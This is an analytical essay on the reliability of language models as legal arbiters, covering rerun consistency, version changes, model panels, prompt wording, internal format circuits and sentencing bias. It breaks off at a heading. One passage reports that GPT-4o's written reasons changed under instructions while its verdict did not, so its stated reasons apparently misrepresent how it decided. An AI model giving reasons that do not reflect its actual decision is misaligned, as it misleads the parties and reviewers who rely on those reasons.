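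Suzuki, who works for a company that built a system to stop other requests from affecting a model's output, ran the open model Gemma 4 31B on software with a feature that does this. Across 700 outputs over two days, repeats of the same prompt matched to the last character. With the feature off and eight senders submitting requests at once, the label changed on 5 of the 70 prompts. The feature made the run 18 percent slower, which seems acceptable for a court that hosts its own model.

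An outcome can be exactly repeatable and still be arbitrary. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme mention a Virginia judge whom the state's supreme court removed for settling a child custody question by tossing a coin. His decision would have been just as arbitrary if he had recorded the result of the toss and reused it. Similarly, a model that is evenly balanced on a hard case may return the same winner every time on identical software, even though a rounding error determined that result.

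### Reasons vary more than verdicts

Suzuki's table shows that Claude Opus 5.5, accessed through Anthropic's own service, changed its label on 11 prompts but cited different passages on 23. A party could therefore lose twice on different evidence, which matters to anyone who wants to appeal.

The variation can begin earlier, when a model works out what a case is about. *From Judgments to Issues*, a 2026 study of extracting legal reasoning from court decisions, had one model list the legal issues in 50 judgments twice. The model's two lists scored 78.3 percent for overlap, where 100 percent means identical, compared with 88.1 percent for two human experts. The gap was much wider for the legal references attached to each issue, where the model scored 73.2 percent and the experts 97.1 percent.

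National Law Review's *Same Question, Different Answers* (2025) describes a test in which four models from OpenAI and Anthropic each repeated every task 1,000 times. Answers counted as consistent only if both the reasoning and the outcome matched. Consistency was 97 to 100 percent on multiple-choice questions about legal knowledge, 17 to 61 percent on complex legal analysis, and below 26 percent on complex research tasks. Part of that drop comes from the strict definition, since long answers can differ in more places. Breaking the work into fewer and shorter subtasks raised consistency on analysis to between 62 and 92 percent, which suggests that an operator should give a model arbiter one issue at a time.

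### Two models on 99 consumer disputes

Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*, a post by Federico Ast, William George and Robert Dean, reports a test on real disputes. Customers of Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange, complain about unauthorised withdrawals, failed transfers and disputed charges. Lemon sends some of these complaints to Kleros, an online service that draws a panel of jurors at random from its community. Ast, George and Dean, with members of the Kleros research team, gave 99 of the disputes to two models, with the same decision rules the jurors had received.

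The three men have a commercial interest in the subject. Ast founded and runs Kleros, George directs its research, and Dean sits on its supervisory board. Kleros sells dispute resolution to companies and features a Lemon representative's praise on its website. A finding that no single model can be trusted suits Kleros because it sells panels. However, the three men have made the data available, so others can check the counts.

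ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the consumer in 3 of the 99 disputes and Claude Opus 4.7 in 14, so they disagreed on at least 11 disputes, and on as many as 17 if they sided with entirely different consumers. Ast, George and Dean say that Claude came closer to the human jurors. But the jurors are members of an online community and nobody has established the correct outcomes, so agreeing with them doesn't make Claude right. If most of the complaints were weak, 3 consumer wins could be closer to the correct number than 14.

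Models can differ far more than this. Rizner's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* summarises an experiment with Matthew Krzus that collected 158,388 pieces of advice from five models. The models advised a business that had received a better offer and could break its existing contract while fully compensating the other side. GPT-5 advised breaking the contract every time, Gemini Pro 71.3 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 3.9 percent of the time. All the models correctly calculated the price at which a breach became profitable, so they probably disagreed about whether a promise is worth keeping for its own sake.

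Rizner's experiment shows that a consistency test on one model can miss disagreement between models. A tester who repeated the question only to GPT-5 would see perfect consistency, and one who repeated it only to Claude would see nearly perfect consistency, but neither would learn that another model gave the opposite answer. The experiment tested business advice, which is a different task from deciding a case, and Rizner works for Filevine, a legal software company.

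### What changed between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8

The Kleros team also ran the 99 disputes through the next version of Claude, Opus 4.8. The two versions agreed on 88 disputes. Of the 11 that changed, ten went from the consumer to the company and one went the other way. Opus 4.7 had found for 14 consumers, so four consumers won under both versions, and the remaining 84 disputes went to the company both times.

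| | Opus 4.8: consumer | Opus 4.8: company | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7: consumer | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Opus 4.7: company | 1 | 84 | 85 |
| Total | 5 | 94 | 99 |

Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 agreed on 88 of 99 disputes, or 89 percent. Opus 4.8 answered "company" in 94 of them, so a program that always printed "company" would have agreed with it more often than Opus 4.7 did. When two arbiters both favor one outcome this heavily, they will agree on most cases even if they have nothing else in common.

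Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, *pₒ*, with the agreement expected by chance, *pₑ*, from two arbiters who find for each side at these rates but do so independently:

κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

Chance agreement is (14/99 × 5/99) + (85/99 × 94/99), or about 0.822. Kappa is therefore (0.889 − 0.822) / (1 − 0.822), or about 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The program that always prints "company" scores 0. With so few consumer wins, the estimate is rough, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.65. The table supports the same point, since at least one version found for the consumer in 15 disputes but both did so in only four.

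An exact sign test takes account of the direction of the changes, which kappa does not measure and a consumer would care about most. If the two versions were the same arbiter and the 11 changes came only from chance between runs, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Of the 2,048 possible sequences of 11 tosses, 12 have at least ten heads and 12 have at least ten tails, so the probability of a split at least this lopsided is 24/2,048, or about 0.01.

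Random variation between runs is therefore unlikely to explain the pattern as a whole, though it may account for some of the individual changes. Having each version decide each dispute many times would distinguish random variation from differences between versions. The same statistical test also shows a significant difference between ChatGPT 5.5 and Opus 4.7, with a p-value between about 0.001 and 0.013, depending on how many disputes both models decided for the consumer.

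Neither statistic shows which version was right. On the same complaints, Lemon's customers won 14 times before the upgrade and five times after it. Ast, George and Dean read the reasoning in the changed cases and attribute the shift to the newer version applying the burden of proof more strictly, which might be an improvement.

GPT-4.1 did worse than the older GPT-4o on the road accident, and upgrades have brought little gain elsewhere too. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) swapped the model used to grade other models' answers. Accuracy never changed by more than 2.2 percentage points between successive MiniMax releases from M2 to M2.7, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Among Qwen3 models of increasing size, only the step up from the smallest brought a reliable gain, and only on two of the four datasets.

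Two versions of a model can be equally accurate and still decide some cases differently. If an upgrade corrects ten decisions and gets ten others wrong that were previously right, the score stays the same but 20 disputes have different outcomes. An institution that changes its model should therefore compare the two versions case by case, as the Kleros team did, before it looks at the overall score.

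### Whether a panel of models helps

Arbitration often uses three arbitrators instead of one, and in the Wolters Kluwer post, Ast, George and Dean propose panels of models too. They point out that models are cheap enough for a panel to have dozens of members, and they expect a large panel to average out its members' leanings.

A majority vote can be more accurate than a single arbiter if the arbiters err independently. If three arbiters are each right 80 percent of the time, all three are right with probability 0.8³, or 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 0.384. The majority is therefore right 89.6 percent of the time, and with nine such arbiters the figure rises to 98.0 percent. If all the arbiters err on the same cases, however, the majority is right 80 percent of the time no matter how many there are.

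Real panels fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose every arbiter gets the same one case in ten wrong, and on the other nine each is independently right eight times out of nine. Each arbiter is still right 80 percent of the time overall. A majority of three is now right 86.9 percent of the time and a majority of nine 89.9 percent, but no panel, however large, can exceed 90 percent, because extra votes don't help with the cases that every arbiter gets wrong.

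In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how far models share their mistakes. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always err together. The nine models were therefore equivalent to 2.2 independent votes under the standard formula *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the number of models and *ρ* is the average correlation.

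The panel was right on 72.0 percent of the items, while the best single model scored 71.8 percent. Kohli estimates that nine models with the same individual accuracy but independent errors would have reached about 94 percent. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. Unanimous answers were more reliable, at 90.9 percent correct, but a court would be making a serious mistake if it treated a unanimous panel as practically infallible.

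These were not legal questions, and the models date mostly from 2024 and 2025. Panels have done somewhat better elsewhere. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, used a panel of 21 combinations of model and prompt. The panel was worth about 2.6 independent votes, but it still outperformed each of its members. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a model from a different company probably helps a panel more than adding another version of one it already has.

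Polling a single model repeatedly mainly reduces the effect of chance. If a model decides for the cardholder in 70 percent of runs, she has a 30 percent chance of losing on a single run but less than a 3 percent chance of losing a majority vote over 21 runs. This is fairer in that two people with the same case will nearly always get the same answer. But if the model is usually wrong about a case, a majority vote makes the wrong answer more likely. A model that is right in 40 percent of runs is right in only 35 percent of majority votes over three runs.

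Yang and colleagues found very little gain from repetition. When they sampled the same Qwen3 model several times on a set of adversarial comparisons, its errors correlated at 0.94 to 0.97. The smallest model scored 46.3 percent with one vote and 48.2 percent with five. Juries that mixed different models also scored lower than would be expected if the models voted independently.

The Lemon disputes show how a panel can dilute one model's leaning. If ChatGPT 5.5, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 decided by majority, using the votes they actually cast, the four consumers who won under both Claude versions would win. ChatGPT's three votes for consumers could add at most three more, so between four and seven would win, compared with 14 under Opus 4.7 alone. Whoever chooses the panel's members still has a large influence on the outcome.

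### Agreement is not correctness

An arbiter can be consistent because it keeps making the same mistake. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested models three times on 30 questions about contracts. In one set of results, 24 questions received the same label all three times, but three of those labels were wrong. In another set, 25 questions did, and four of the labels were wrong. Only 21 questions in each set were answered correctly every time.

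Fast "decision models", which return a choice and a probability, can also be consistent without being reliably accurate. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), five such models compared 50 pairs of answers twice. Four made the same choice both times for every pair, and the fifth did so for 96 percent of pairs. Yet on one set of 270 comparisons, the four models whose accuracy the paper reports were right only 73 to 80 percent of the time.

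Agreement between different models has the same weakness. The three models Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested agreed with each other on 70 to 79 percent of decisions but with the courts on only 46 to 54 percent. The courts had been divided, so disagreeing with them doesn't reliably indicate error. The o1 summaries may also have favoured one side in some cases, which would push all three models towards the same answer.

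Sometimes agreement hides a legitimate difference of opinion rather than an error. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) gave three trained examiners and 26 models 15 answers from a mock Thai bar exam to grade. Agreement was 0.36 among the examiners and 0.77 among three leading models, on a measure that corrects for chance as kappa does.

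Nearly all of that difference came from three answers. In each, the candidate reached the correct conclusion without citing the provision that decided the question, an omission the grading rules don't cover. One examiner considered the reasoning unusable and gave 1 or 2 points out of 10, while the other two gave between 6 and 8. Of the 26 models, 22 gave scores in or near the range of the more generous pair, three landed in between, and one came close to the strict examiner on only two of the three answers. Without those three answers, the examiners scored 0.73 and the three models 0.79.

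Three answers to one exam question are weak evidence for a general claim. But if models agree as closely on legal disputes, adding models to a panel would not restore the competing answers that appeal courts lose when one model decides every case. The panel's near-unanimity would also make an open question look settled.

### Disclosing the model and its version

Parties to an arbitration usually know who their arbitrator is and can object to a conflict of interest. Ast, George and Dean argue for similar rights when a model decides the case. Institutions would keep lists of approved models, the procedural record would name the model and version, and a party could challenge a model with a known leaning. They worry, plausibly, that a company that writes the dispute clause in its customers' contracts could test several models on old complaints and specify the one that most often rules in its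 favor.

Rizner suggests that parties agree on a "model of record" in advance. This would stop either side from choosing a favorable model after the dispute arises, but the model has to remain available. Suttle and Lillis began their experiments with Google's Gemini 3 Pro preview, but Google withdrew it before they had finished, so they had to rerun their earlier prompts on its successor. Someone appealing an award months later could likewise find that the model that decided the case is no longer available to re-examine.

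A model's name may not identify it precisely enough. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) requested the "latest" version of a grading model called Jev and did not record which version answered in its main runs. Suzuki found that Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its full output on 31 of 70 prompts through one service and on 2 through another. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same label in all five runs on each day, but on one or two prompts the label changed from the first day to the second, even though the model's name stayed the same.

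A useful disclosure would therefore include the exact version, the service, the settings, the date, the full prompt and the complete output. It should also state how many times the operator ran the case. If a model finds for the bank in only 10 percent of runs, an operator who runs the case 20 times has an 88 percent chance of getting at least one decision in the bank's favour, and could issue only that one.

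## How the wording of the prompt changes the decision

An operator who wants a particular verdict can rerun a case until it appears, but rewording the question may produce it sooner. In the card dispute, the operator could ask "Must the bank refund the €640?" or "Is the cardholder entitled to €640 from the bank?" Both questions call for the same ruling under clause 9, so a sound arbiter should answer them the same way. The ruling also shouldn't depend on whether the prompt asks for "yes or no" or "no or yes", or on which outcome it lists first.

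Other changes to a prompt are instructions that the model is supposed to follow. An operator might tell the model to decide as a legal realist, weigh the cardholder's hardship, study worked examples or reason before answering. If no instruction affected the verdict, the operator would have no control over how the model decides.

### Judges who ask models what words mean

Much of the legal research on wording concerns a narrow question that judges have already put to models, which is what a word or phrase ordinarily means. US judges often read a contract or statute as ordinary speakers of English would understand it. Kevin Newsom, the appellate judge who asked a model about "landscaping" and the trampoline, did so again in a second case in 2024, which depended on whether threatening someone with a gun means that the person was "physically restrained". Newsom reasoned that models can predict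 how people use words because they learn from every kind of writing, from dissertations to gossip columns. Harvard Law School reports that he later told a panel he would not want judges to ask ChatGPT the very question they have to decide.

In *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025), Jonathan Choi tested how much models' answers depend on phrasing. According to *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2026), he took five contract questions from an article that had favoured using models for interpretation, and had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 paraphrases of each. He then measured the probability of one answer relative to the other. The probabilities varied considerably with the phrasing, across several models and several ways of processing their output.

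Purushothama and colleagues point out that some of Claude's paraphrases changed more than the wording. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) objects that Choi reports how widely the probabilities spread but not how often the verdict flips. A wider spread does not necessarily mean more flips. If a model's probability of finding for the cardholder ranged from 70 to 95 percent across paraphrases, the more likely verdict would always be the same, but if it ranged only from 45 to 55 percent, the more likely verdict would depend on the paraphrase.

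Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, object to any use of language models to find the ordinary meaning of legal terms. Supporters hope that a model can supply evidence of meaning and so reduce the judge's discretion. Pruss and Allen reply that inferring ordinary meaning still requires discretion, that applying a legal term always involves a value judgment, and that meaning gathered from a crowd has no democratic legitimacy. The experiments on wording support the first point, since someone has to choose how to word the question. The other two would hold even if a model were perfectly consistent and matched public opinion exactly. A defender of ordinary meaning could answer that people must be able to understand the rules that bind them. That answer is fairly persuasive for an insurance policy sold to the public, but much less so for a word like "reasonable", where the judge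 has to decide what conduct is acceptable.

### Nine ways to ask about an insurance claim

Purushothama and colleagues asked fifteen models whether an insurance policy covered a loss, using nine forms of the question that they wrote by hand. They used 138 short scenarios based on real policies. In one, a policy covers "car accessories (while in or on the car)" and a minor accident damages the driver's GPS system. Fourteen of the models were open models, which anyone can download and run, with up to 70 billion parameters. The other was GPT-4.

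The researchers compared the probabilities of the possible first tokens and took the more likely answer as the model's verdict, so random sampling between runs explains little of the variation. The table shows how often each form of the question led a model to give an answer that differed from the majority of its nine answers about the same scenario.

| Form of the question | Went against the model's majority |
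|---|---|
| Is John covered, yes or no? | 9% |
| Is John covered, no or yes? | 13% |
| Is John not covered? | 24% |
| Do you agree that John is covered? | 24% |
| Do you agree that John is not covered? | 50% |
| Do you disagree that John is covered? | 61% |
| Do you disagree that John is not covered? | 44% |
| A. Covered, B. Not covered | 39% |
| A. Not covered, B. Covered | 24% |

Only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario produced the same verdict under all nine forms. A single dissenting answer is enough to fail that standard, so the share of dissenting answers is more informative. Across all the models, 32 percent of answers differed from the majority verdict for the same model and scenario, compared with about 36 percent if every answer were decided by a coin toss.

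Small models account for much of this sensitivity to wording. A program that always printed "yes", or "A" when offered a list, would find coverage under five of the nine forms of the prompt and no coverage under the other four. The smallest instruction-tuned Llama model split five to four on 129 of the 138 scenarios, which suggests that it was hardly using the scenario. GPT-4 was much more consistent, with about 18 percent of its answers in the minority for their scenario.

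Some of these questions are also hard for people, especially "do you disagree that John is not covered?" Even without the four forms that caused the most trouble, the answers were unanimous in only 33 percent of cases.

The scenarios came from an earlier survey of 1,338 American speakers of English, so the researchers could compare the models with about 30 people per scenario. GPT-4 came closest to the human answers when asked the plain yes-or-no question. Its probabilities accounted for 60 percent of the variation in how many people found coverage (an R² of 0.60), and it predicted the majority's answer 83 percent of the time. The 83 percent overstates its accuracy, because the researchers used the human answers to set the cutoff between yes and no. Always answering "covered" would have matched the majority 61 percent of the time.

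GPT-4 was sometimes confident when it was wrong. In one scenario, a sculptor fills her bathtub with paint, the tub cracks and the paint damages her walls. Her policy covers escapes of water from an "internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, but only 17 percent of people did.

In *Traditional and Computational Canons*, Eric Martínez is more optimistic, finding that in disputes courts had already decided, models predict how the public reads a text about as well as judges who use dictionaries and the traditional rules of interpretation. A model that is wrong a fifth of the time may therefore be no worse than a judge using those methods. But the 83 percent figure in the insurance study came from the best of nine questions, and a party who understood this could press the court to ask the model one of the others, which Purushothama and colleagues call "prompt shopping".

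Newer models do not always match people either. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) asked models and people 25 questions about what is reasonable. The models' answers tended to align with people's but varied less, and appeared to lean towards governments and corporations. That lean would be a concern for insurance customers, whose disputes are with companies.

### Where the format effect arises inside a model

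*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) looks for the cause of this inconsistency inside five open models of 7 to 27 billion parameters. The models graded text and did not decide disputes. One of them, Gemma 3 12B, rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake as 3 out of 5. When the researchers asked for a yes-or-no answer instead, it labelled them not similar.

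The researchers ran each model on pairs of closely matched prompts that called for different ratings. They estimated how much each internal connection contributed to the difference between the two ratings. To check the estimate, they took the run on one prompt and replaced the activity in the most important connections with activity from the run on the other prompt. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, changing at most 200 connections reproduced nearly all of the difference in ratings.

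They then traced the yes-or-no version of the same task and compared the two sets of connections. In Gemma 3 12B they examined 17 attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Three were used for both formats, nine only for ratings and five only for yes-or-no labels. Disabling the shared components, which were not all attention heads, destroyed the models' ability to grade. In four of the five models, this did no more damage to general knowledge than disabling the same number of components at random.

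Feldhus and colleagues conclude that the models compute one underlying judgment, which separate components near the output convert into a rating or a label, and that this conversion is the fragile step. One of Purushothama and colleagues' results fits this account. When they asked Llama 3.3 70B whether it agreed that the policyholder was "not covered", its probabilities still weakly followed human opinion, but nearly all of its answers were "not covered". But nobody has traced the cause in that model.

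An operator who runs an open model could in principle read the underlying judgment directly and skip its conversion into a printed label. A court that uses a closed model through an online service can't do this, so the losing party has to accept the label. The explanation also covers only changes of format. When the researchers paraphrased the instructions but kept the format, the important connections in the model stayed much the same, so paraphrases that flip a verdict probably do so in some other way.

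### Instructions meant to change the decision

Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o decide the war crimes appeal more like the federal judges had. With the original prompt, the rates at which the model and the judges upheld the conviction differed by an average of 21 percentage points across the four versions of the case.

Since language models are built to predict text, Posner and Saran first asked GPT-4o to predict how many of 25 federal judges would uphold the conviction, instead of asking it to decide the case. It answered 18 for three versions of the case and 17 for the fourth, although the real judges had upheld the conviction at rates ranging from 40 to 100 percent. The gap between the model and the judges grew slightly, to 23 points.

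They then told GPT-4o to take into account how sympathetic the defendant was, "as this is something that real judges often consider". The gap fell to 18 points, the smallest with any of their prompts, but GPT-4o still treated the remorseful Horvat and the defiant Vuković alike. In its written reasons, it often mentioned Horvat's work for reconciliation and then dismissed it as irrelevant to his guilt. Instead, the effect of precedent disappeared, although GPT-4o still referred to precedent in 89 percent of its reasons.

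Dropping precedent brought GPT-4o closer to the judges because of an oddity in the judges' results. When the precedent pointed towards reversal, the judges upheld about 86 percent of convictions, while GPT-4o upheld about 76 percent under the original prompt. GPT-4o moved towards the judges' rate by upholding more of these convictions. It had not acquired the trait Posner and Saran were trying to produce, and it no longer followed precedent, which had been the best evidence that it was applying the law.

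The average gap is a poor target in any case. The published differences imply that the judges upheld about 40, 83, 88 and 100 percent of convictions in the four versions. A program that upheld every conviction without reading the file would have an average gap of 22 points. One that upheld 86 percent of them at random would have a gap of 16, smaller than that of any prompt Posner and Saran tried. Measuring how much the verdicts change when the defendant or the precedent changes would detect both programs, because their verdicts don't depend on either.

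Posner and Saran also used *The Case of the Speluncean Explorers*, a 1949 article by the legal philosopher Lon Fuller. In it, explorers trapped in a cave kill and eat one of their party, and five fictional judges disagree about whether they are guilty of murder. GPT-4o read the article and predicted how each judge would decide Horvat's appeal when the precedent supported his conviction. It predicted two votes to uphold, two to reverse and one abstention. But when Posner and Saran told it to adopt each judge's philosophy and decide the appeal, it upheld the conviction every time.

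Under the realist instruction, GPT-4o wrote about the realities of modern warfare and the need to hold commanders accountable, then reached its usual result. The instruction changed the stated reasons but not the verdict, which suggests that those reasons don't faithfully explain how the model decided. It is weaker evidence that the model can't decide as a realist, because a sincere realist could also uphold this conviction as a matter of policy, to make it easier to punish those who supply war criminals. A case in which nearly every realist would depart from the rule would have been a better test.

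Only one of Posner and Saran's prompts produced a significant sympathy effect. It asked GPT-4o to act as a legal scholar and say whether the trial court had decided correctly. With this prompt, the model also followed precedent more closely than before. Posner and Saran present these results as bringing the model closer to the judges. By their description, however, GPT-4o agreed more often with the conviction of the *sympathetic* defendant, whereas the judges had been more lenient to him. Unless they mixed up the defendants in that description, the model moved further from the judges in this respect.

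The effect may also be due to chance. Its p-value was 0.012, but Posner and Saran tried at least five prompts that could have revealed a sympathy effect. If there were no real effect, five independent tests would produce at least one result that strong about 6 percent of the time. When Posner and Saran later repeated the original experiment with the same prompts and seeds, 24 of the 100 verdicts changed, though the overall pattern held. They acknowledge that they can't be certain whether the changes they saw under new prompts came from the instructions or from chance.

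Instructions do sometimes change how a model decides. Katz and Zamir's models, which included GPT-4o, set the law aside when told to decide according to justice. Their instruction replaced the aim of the decision, while Posner and Saran's asked the model, acting as an appeals judge, to also consider something that appeals judges are supposed to ignore. Worked examples can help too. In earlier research that Purushothama and colleagues cite, InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, overestimated how much people would agree about insurance clauses, and a few examples reduced the error. In the war crimes appeal, GPT-4o decided much the same way whether it gave reasons or only a verdict.

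### Whether stronger models are steadier

Defenders of model arbiters can argue that newer models are more consistent than GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In Posner and Saran's road accident case, GPT-5 followed the law in every run, and did so again when the prompt stated that the case was part of an experiment.

That is good evidence about one dispute but not much more, because the dispute was easy for GPT-5. A model that gives the right answer 99.9 percent of the time could become ten times as likely to err under a new prompt and still be right in 99 percent of runs. In a close case, a much smaller effect could change which side wins. Telling the model about the experiment also added information, so the result doesn't show how GPT-5 would respond to paraphrases of the original question.

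Research on insurance clauses gives the reply broader support. Purushothama and colleagues report that a 2026 follow-up study tested GPT-5 on similar scenarios with fewer question forms. With reasoning switched on, the model was fairly robust to changes in the form of the question, but its answers still matched human judgments poorly. *Speaking of Language* (2026) similarly summarises the research as showing that the leading models are less sensitive to phrasing than smaller ones but sometimes give an implausible answer to a yes-or-no question.

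A reasoning step does not guarantee better answers. Gubelmann and Hongler (2026), in *Too Fast, Too Shallow*, tested models on constitutional reasoning. Over 196,000 evaluations, the models labelled fewer than 70 percent of items correctly. GPT-4o and the open reasoning models did worse than some moderately sized models that do not reason before answering.

The widest comparison of recent models, *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), used grading tasks. It tested 25 models on 880 items, each under two wordings that asked for the same thing. It also repeated identical prompts to measure how often the verdict changed when the wording did not. One task was to say whether a statement was correct, and another was to rate the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of verdicts that changed for four of the models.

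| Model | Statement, rerun | Statement, reworded | Rating, rerun | Rating, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1% | 2% | 10% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 4% | 8% | 26% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 9% | 11% | 33% | 38% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 12% | 0% | 33% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 were much steadier than the old Llama model on the yes-or-no question, but Opus 4.7 still changed about a quarter of its ratings when the wording changed. Across the models whose answers were stable enough across reruns to interpret, rewording lowered agreement by 18 percentage points on ratings and 6 on statements, beyond the drop from rerunning alone. Ratings have more possible answers, but they were still the least stable task when the researchers collapsed the scale to two values. If the same is true of legal decisions, asking an arbiter for each driver's percentage of fault will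 be riskier than asking who was at fault. Larger models were not reliably steadier than smaller ones from the same family.

### A paraphrase test

An observer who can run an arbiter repeatedly can measure how much its verdicts depend on wording. The observer writes a fixed set of paraphrases of the prompt, say twenty, before running any of them, and keeps the record exactly the same in every run.

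A lawyer for each side should check the set of rewordings, because a small change in wording can alter the legal question. For example, "Has the cardholder shown that she kept her PIN elsewhere?" reverses the burden of proof in clause 9, so a model could answer it differently without making an error. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of their benchmark after making a mistake of this kind. One of its questions swapped the meaning of "yes" and "no", which made every model look less stable than it was.

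The observer then runs the original prompt and every paraphrase ten times. The simplest measure is the share of paraphrases whose more common verdict differs from the original's. If none of the twenty paraphrases changes the verdict, the true share could still be as high as 14 percent, by the same reasoning as for GPT-5's 200 correct answers.

Some flips will be due to chance, so the observer also needs to compare them with plain reruns. Let *pᵢ* be the probability that the arbiter orders a refund under wording *i*. Two runs with that wording disagree with probability 2*pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*). A run with wording *i* and a run with wording *j* disagree with probability *pᵢ*(1 − *pⱼ*) + *pⱼ*(1 − *pᵢ*). Subtracting the average disagreement within the two wordings from the disagreement between them leaves a simple measure of the effect of wording:

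(*pᵢ* − *pⱼ*)²

Suppose the arbiter orders a refund in 90 percent of runs under one wording and 40 percent under another. Two runs with different wordings disagree 58 percent of the time. Two runs with the same wording disagree 18 percent of the time for the first wording and 48 percent for the second, or 33 percent on average. The difference between 58 and 33 percent is 0.25, the square of the 0.5 difference between the two refund rates. The observer can average this squared difference over all pairs of wordings.

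Anyone measuring the effect of rewording should also report how often the model disagrees with itself on plain reruns. An arbiter that tossed a coin would disagree with itself half the time whether or not the prompt was reworded, so rewording would appear to have no effect. DeepSeek V4 Flash shows a milder version of this problem. It changed a third of its ratings on a plain rerun, and rewording added only 5 points to that disagreement. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore draw no conclusion about wording when a model agrees with itself on fewer than 90 percent of reruns.

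The refund rate under each wording is also worth publishing, because it shows how much a party could gain by choosing the question and whether some phrasings consistently favour the bank. It can also help a court decide which cases to give to a model. Carissa Chen, who sent more than 800,000 queries about legal meaning to 16 commercial models, told the Harvard panel that agreement across prompts and models may identify cases where people would also agree. On that view, a dispute whose outcome changes with the phrasing should go to a human.

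*LLMs Are Bad Judges. So Use a Classifier Instead* (Kieffaber, 2025) treats Choi's experiment as the defining test of whether someone is qualified to judge. It reports perfect consistency in a small version of the test for Arbitrus, a product that Kieffaber and colleagues built. Passing is not sufficient, however, because an arbiter that ignores the record would pass too. The observer should also add the photograph of the PIN to the record and run the same twenty paraphrases again, and the bank should now win under every one.

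## Irrelevant facts and the order of evidence

An observer can also keep the question the same and change the record in ways that should not affect the decision. In the card dispute, the cardholder could be a gambler instead of a nurse, or the bank's suspicions could appear after her denial instead of before it. Neither change matters under clause 9. When the arbiter's decision is a number, such as the length of a prison sentence, the observer can measure how much it changes.

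### Chinese sentences with one attribute changed

In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) ran a version of this test on 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments, using 65 attributes that should not affect sentencing. Some describe the defendant or the victim, such as sex, wealth and religion. Others concern the procedure, such as the judge's age or whether the court broadcast the trial online. The attributes have 161 possible values in total, which makes 177,100 combinations of judgment and value. Each version of a case stated one value in a single sentence, such as "Defendant is female", and was otherwise unchanged.

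The researchers prompted each model to act as a judge proficient in Chinese law and to return the crime, the verdict and the sentence in months. The sixteen models came out between January 2024 and January 2025. Most were small or medium-sized and did not reason before answering, so the results describe a generation of models that courts would no longer choose.

Inconsistency, the first of the paper's three measures, is the share of judgments in which the output changes when the attribute changes. At temperature 0, it ranged from 7.5 to 58.8 percent across fifteen models, with a median of 17 percent. Some of those changes would have happened even if the attribute had stayed the same, and the measure doesn't subtract them. Raising the temperature to 1 increased the inconsistency of Amazon's Nova Lite from 19 to 84 percent, and most of that increase must be due to chance.

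Bias is a shift in a consistent direction. Hu and colleagues measured it by comparing each judgment with altered versions and estimating the average percentage change in the sentence. Imbalanced inaccuracy is a difference between groups in how far the model's sentence is from the one the real court imposed.

A model can be biased even if its average error is the same for both groups. Suppose the correct sentence in each of two cases is 150 months, whether the defendant is a man or a woman. Model A's figures come from an illustration by Hu and colleagues, and Model B shows the opposite situation.

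| | Men's sentences | Women's sentences | Average error, men | Average error, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100, 100 | 200, 200 | 50 | 50 |
| Model B | 150, 150 | 100, 200 | 0 | 50 |

Model A gives women prison sentences 100 months longer than men's, but an auditor who checked only the size of its errors would find nothing wrong. Model B gives men and women the same average sentence, but its sentences are correct only for men.

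With 96 comparisons between attribute values for each model, chance alone should produce about ten significant results at the 10 percent significance level. Fourteen of the fifteen models had between 19 and 39, which chance is unlikely to explain. Most individual effects were small, however. For example, Qwen2.5 72B gave women sentences about 4 percent shorter than men's, a difference of less than three months on a five-year term.

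Hu and colleagues write that when the defendant's sex mattered, the models generally treated women more leniently, as human courts tend to. Their detailed results are more mixed, with Gemini Flash 1.5 and Qwen2.5 7B giving women sentences about 11 percent longer and GLM 4 Flash about 6 percent longer. A court therefore couldn't apply the same correction for bias to every model.

Thirteen or fourteen of the fifteen models, depending on the threshold, also showed imbalanced inaccuracy. This may partly repeat the finding of bias. The models' average error was 219 percent of the real sentence, and an error above 100 percent can only come from a sentence that is too long. When a model's sentence is already too long, anything that lengthens it also increases the error.

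The more accurate models tended to show more bias, which Hu and colleagues attribute to models learning the prejudices of real courts along with their sentencing patterns. Noise could explain some of this pattern, because bias is harder to detect in erratic answers, and LFM 40B was both the least accurate model at temperature 0 and the most erratic. The models were not very accurate overall. They missed the real sentence by an average of 65 months, so a model's general error would matter far more for most defendants than its bias related to their sex or religion.

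### Incriminating evidence first or last

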